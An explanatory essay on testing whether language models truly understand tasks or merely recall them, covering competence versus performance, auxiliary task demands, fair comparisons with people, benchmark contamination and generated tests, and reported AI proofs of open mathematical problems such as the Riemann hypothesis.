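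Researchers can't easily rule out that the changed task is harder, because nobody has a general way to measure difficulty. They can count steps, such as by comparing base-9 and base-10 sums that both involve a carry, but this assumes they know which steps are hard for a model. They can avoid that assumption by comparing two variants that differ only in how common they are, such as ciphers with shifts of two and three. With small models only, they could also train one model mainly on base 9 and an identical one mainly on base 10. If each did equally well in its own base, neither base would be much harder in itself.

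Human scores are most useful when people find the changed version easier, because extra difficulty then can't explain why a model does worse on it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares real riddles with questions worded like riddles that have plain answers. The 100 human participants solved 36.7% of the real riddles and 77.4% of the plain questions, whereas language models did better on the real riddles. The models tended to look for an inventive answer to both kinds of question, while people mostly did so only for the real riddles.

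### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is how they use it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that we need the same distinction for machines. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in sentences with many nested clauses because they run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

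Psychologists who study infants often face this problem. A baby who drops a favourite toy may not know that things fall, or may just have poor control of their hands. In one experiment, infants watched puppet shows and didn't have to handle anything. They looked longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seemed to know something about gravity that their play with toys had not revealed.

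Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without assuming human-like knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. One of their examples is an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation before it chooses a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model was capable of finding the right answer, and its first answer was wrong because it had done too little computation.

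Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Roni Katzir's view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) similarly argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how models handle deeply nested sentences. That may be true of nested sentences, but it is not true of reasoning models in general. For example, GPT-5 made far fewer illegal chess moves when it reasoned more.

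### Demands that hide an ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to show how an auxiliary demand differs from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems means the model must also understand the text.

They expected such demands to affect weaker models more, just as they affect younger children more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the digit grids from the first study of GPT-3 and analogies. The models either had to write the missing digits, or the researchers listed possible answers and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The second method raised scores more for smaller models, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.009).

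Guessing may explain part of this result. A model that cannot solve the grids will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck, but it will hardly ever write the right answer without one. The weakest models would therefore have the largest gap between the two scores even if they had no hidden ability.

Hu and Frank's test of grammar avoids this problem, because guessing scores 50% with either method. They used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They either compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences or asked it which was more grammatically correct. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results. When asked directly, models from two of the five families did little better than chance. The difference between the methods was again larger for smaller models, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.046).

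The easier method may also measure a slightly different ability. A model that assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair might still be unable to classify a single sentence as correct or incorrect. So whether a direct question adds an irrelevant demand depends on which ability the researchers want to measure.

If task demands matter less for stronger models, an explanation based on them that was plausible for GPT-3 may not be plausible for a leading model of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because Hu and Frank tested only fairly small models without further training.

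### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which the test allows for the limitations of both people and machines. For example, image-recognition programs had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This looked very unlike human vision, but the programs could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, their choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict.

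Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on complicated nested sentences. The people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test questions. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

It isn't always obvious which test conditions are equal for people and models. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a test of short statements about who kissed, greeted or avoided whom. They recruited 120 people and let half of them reread each statement after seeing the question. Those who could reread got 85.2% right, and those who could not got 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81% and a version of o1 scored 100%.

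Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural, and GPT-4 did better than people on it. But a language model can use every word of the prompt while it answers, which is more like being able to reread. GPT-4 did slightly worse than people who could reread, while o1 did better than both groups of people. Whether GPT-4 does better than people therefore depends on whether we think the test should let them reread.

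When researchers test people and models on changed tasks, they mostly compare how far each group's score falls from the original version to the changed one, rather than the scores themselves. A disadvantage that affects both versions equally should make little difference to that comparison, but some disadvantages matter only on the changed version. In the letter puzzles, people could look back at the shuffled alphabet for as long as they liked, while some models had to answer in at most ten tokens. Neither group needed to consult a list for the ordinary alphabet, so the token limit probably made the models' scores fall further from the ordinary alphabet to the shuffled one.

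Researchers may also overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". In several studies of changed tasks, researchers assumed that the change would hardly affect people but did not test anyone. The best safeguard is to test people on both versions of the task, under conditions chosen before anyone sees the results.

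### Keeping excuses testable

Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it, and against dismissing a successful method because people would use a different one. They point out that a model could learn a general way to add that no person uses and still be good at addition. A model that looked up every sum in an enormous table would not be good at addition, because it would fail on sums the table didn't contain.

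Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A network could develop a general method while still storing memorised answers, and it did poorly on new sums until further training removed those answers. This complicates the distinction between reasoning and reciting, because a model that recites the usual answer to a changed problem may also have a general method, even though recall determined its answer that time.

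The opposite worry is that supporters can excuse any failure this way, blaming the prompt, then the tokens, then the time limit, and never admitting that the model lacks the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes excusing a failure only if the excuse explains it better than a lack of the ability would. Its example is a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as letters.

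An excuse for a lower score should also be testable. Researchers should name the demand they think caused the gap before running the test, remove it from both versions, and see whether the gap closes. Suppose a model scores 90% on the default task and 60% on the variant, and someone attributes the gap to trouble with counting. If help with counting raises the scores to 92% and 89%, counting probably caused most of the gap. If it raises them to 98% and 68%, the model had trouble counting in both versions, but something else caused the 30-point gap.

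Any help given to the model must not solve the problem for it. People still disagree about whether running code did so when GPT-4 succeeded with shuffled alphabets. Webb and colleagues identified one demand of the task, finding a letter's place in the new order, and removed it by letting the model run code. They included a good control, but their critics think that this step is part of the puzzle. Researchers on both sides could reduce such disagreements by deciding beforehand what help is acceptable.

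Sometimes the failure remains after researchers remove the demand. One of Firestone's examples is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised Nim with people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence of a real limit than his inability to speak.

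Firestone draws a similar conclusion about an older kind of image-recognition network that had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. The pictures were simple, and the networks and people had the same two possible answers. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. This rules out the easy explanations for the failure, though a different kind of network could still succeed, as could these networks on a different test.

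No experiment can rule out every alternative explanation for a lower score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt could always turn out to remove a gap. Researchers can only test the plausible alternatives, and each one they rule out makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability.

### Why a high score is ambiguous too

A model may do well on a variant because it has practised problems of the same kind, even if the exact question is new. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

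A model may also recognise a disguised problem and use a strategy it already knows, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done with some of the renamed planning problems. The model still has to work out which random string stands for which action, but its score is weaker evidence that it could solve a problem with an unfamiliar structure.

The model may instead translate the problem into a familiar one, for example by converting a sum from base 7 to base 10 and back. This alone doesn't seem to count against understanding, since converting the sum correctly requires knowing what the digits mean in both bases. People often do the same. Mathematicians, for example, turn questions about shapes into equations even when they understand the shapes well. Webb and colleagues describe mapping an unfamiliar problem onto a familiar one as the basic role of analogy in problem solving.

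However, some translations take little understanding. A model may have learned to number the items in a list as a routine step and do it whether or not it helps. To test for this, researchers can change the problem so that the routine translation gives a wrong answer. In ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from 1, subtracting 1 from every index works for lists but not for dictionaries. A model that understands why the subtraction works should leave it out for dictionaries. Researchers could also use problems that are hard to translate into a familiar form, since a model that depends on translation should do much worse on them.

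### Old variants and new ones

Variants lose much of their value once researchers publish them. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a test gets older. A shuffled alphabet that was new to GPT-3 may be familiar to a model trained three years later.

Even if no developer tries to cheat, models can become better at a popular test without improving as much at the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that when many developers try to improve their scores on such a test, they end up choosing techniques that suit it.

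One remedy is to generate new questions whenever they are needed. With *VeRA* (2026), researchers write a template for a kind of question and a program that computes the answer, so they can produce new examples with known answers. Because the same system can produce training data, *VeRA* recommends holding some of the material back for testing. *BeyondBench* (2025) says that each generated problem should have either one solution or a complete list of solutions, because otherwise a test might mark a valid answer as wrong.

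A task can be familiar even when its questions are new. A randomly shuffled alphabet is almost certainly new, because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters. If a developer trained a model on a million puzzles in other shuffled alphabets, though, working with a new one would be a familiar task. This training might give the model a useful general skill, but the test would no longer measure how the model copes with a kind of change it hasn't practised.

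Researchers need to invent new kinds of change as well as new questions. They can also keep the old variants and compare them with new ones of the same kind. If a model scores 97% with the published alphabet and 80% with ten new ones, it has probably benefited from seeing the published one. If it scores 97% with both, memory of the published alphabet can't explain its success.

### Proofs of open problems

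Unsolved problems offer a different kind of evidence, because the training data can't contain their solutions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

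There were other such successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

Claude could not have recalled a proof that did not exist. It could have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, and they had failed to find the right combination for more than 160 years. Some AI proofs also contain new ideas. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof of it contains a completely new construction.

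The mathematician Levent Alpöge says he guided Claude's approach until near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), so that proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Even so, these results are very strong evidence against the claim that language models can only recite. A low score on a variant is no longer a good reason to believe that claim about the best models.

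The proofs say much less about how reliable a model is on small, unfamiliar variants. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard every failed attempt, especially when a computer can check the result. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

A system with a 1% chance of solving a very hard problem on each attempt would almost certainly solve it eventually if it could keep trying, but it would score about 1% on a test that allowed one attempt at each of many such problems. This illustrates how a system could make a great discovery and still fail often, though most tests of changed tasks use far easier problems.

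Proving a new theorem also involves a different kind of novelty from following a changed rule. The Riemann hypothesis was an unsolved problem, but Claude could work on it with the ordinary definitions and rules of mathematics, which it had met many times in training. A problem in base 9 or a shuffled alphabet is easy, but the model has to stop following a familiar rule. A model could be excellent at finding long arguments and still occasionally apply the usual rule when a question looks familiar. Kelly and colleagues found occasional mistakes of this kind on short, easy questions in the same month that Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.
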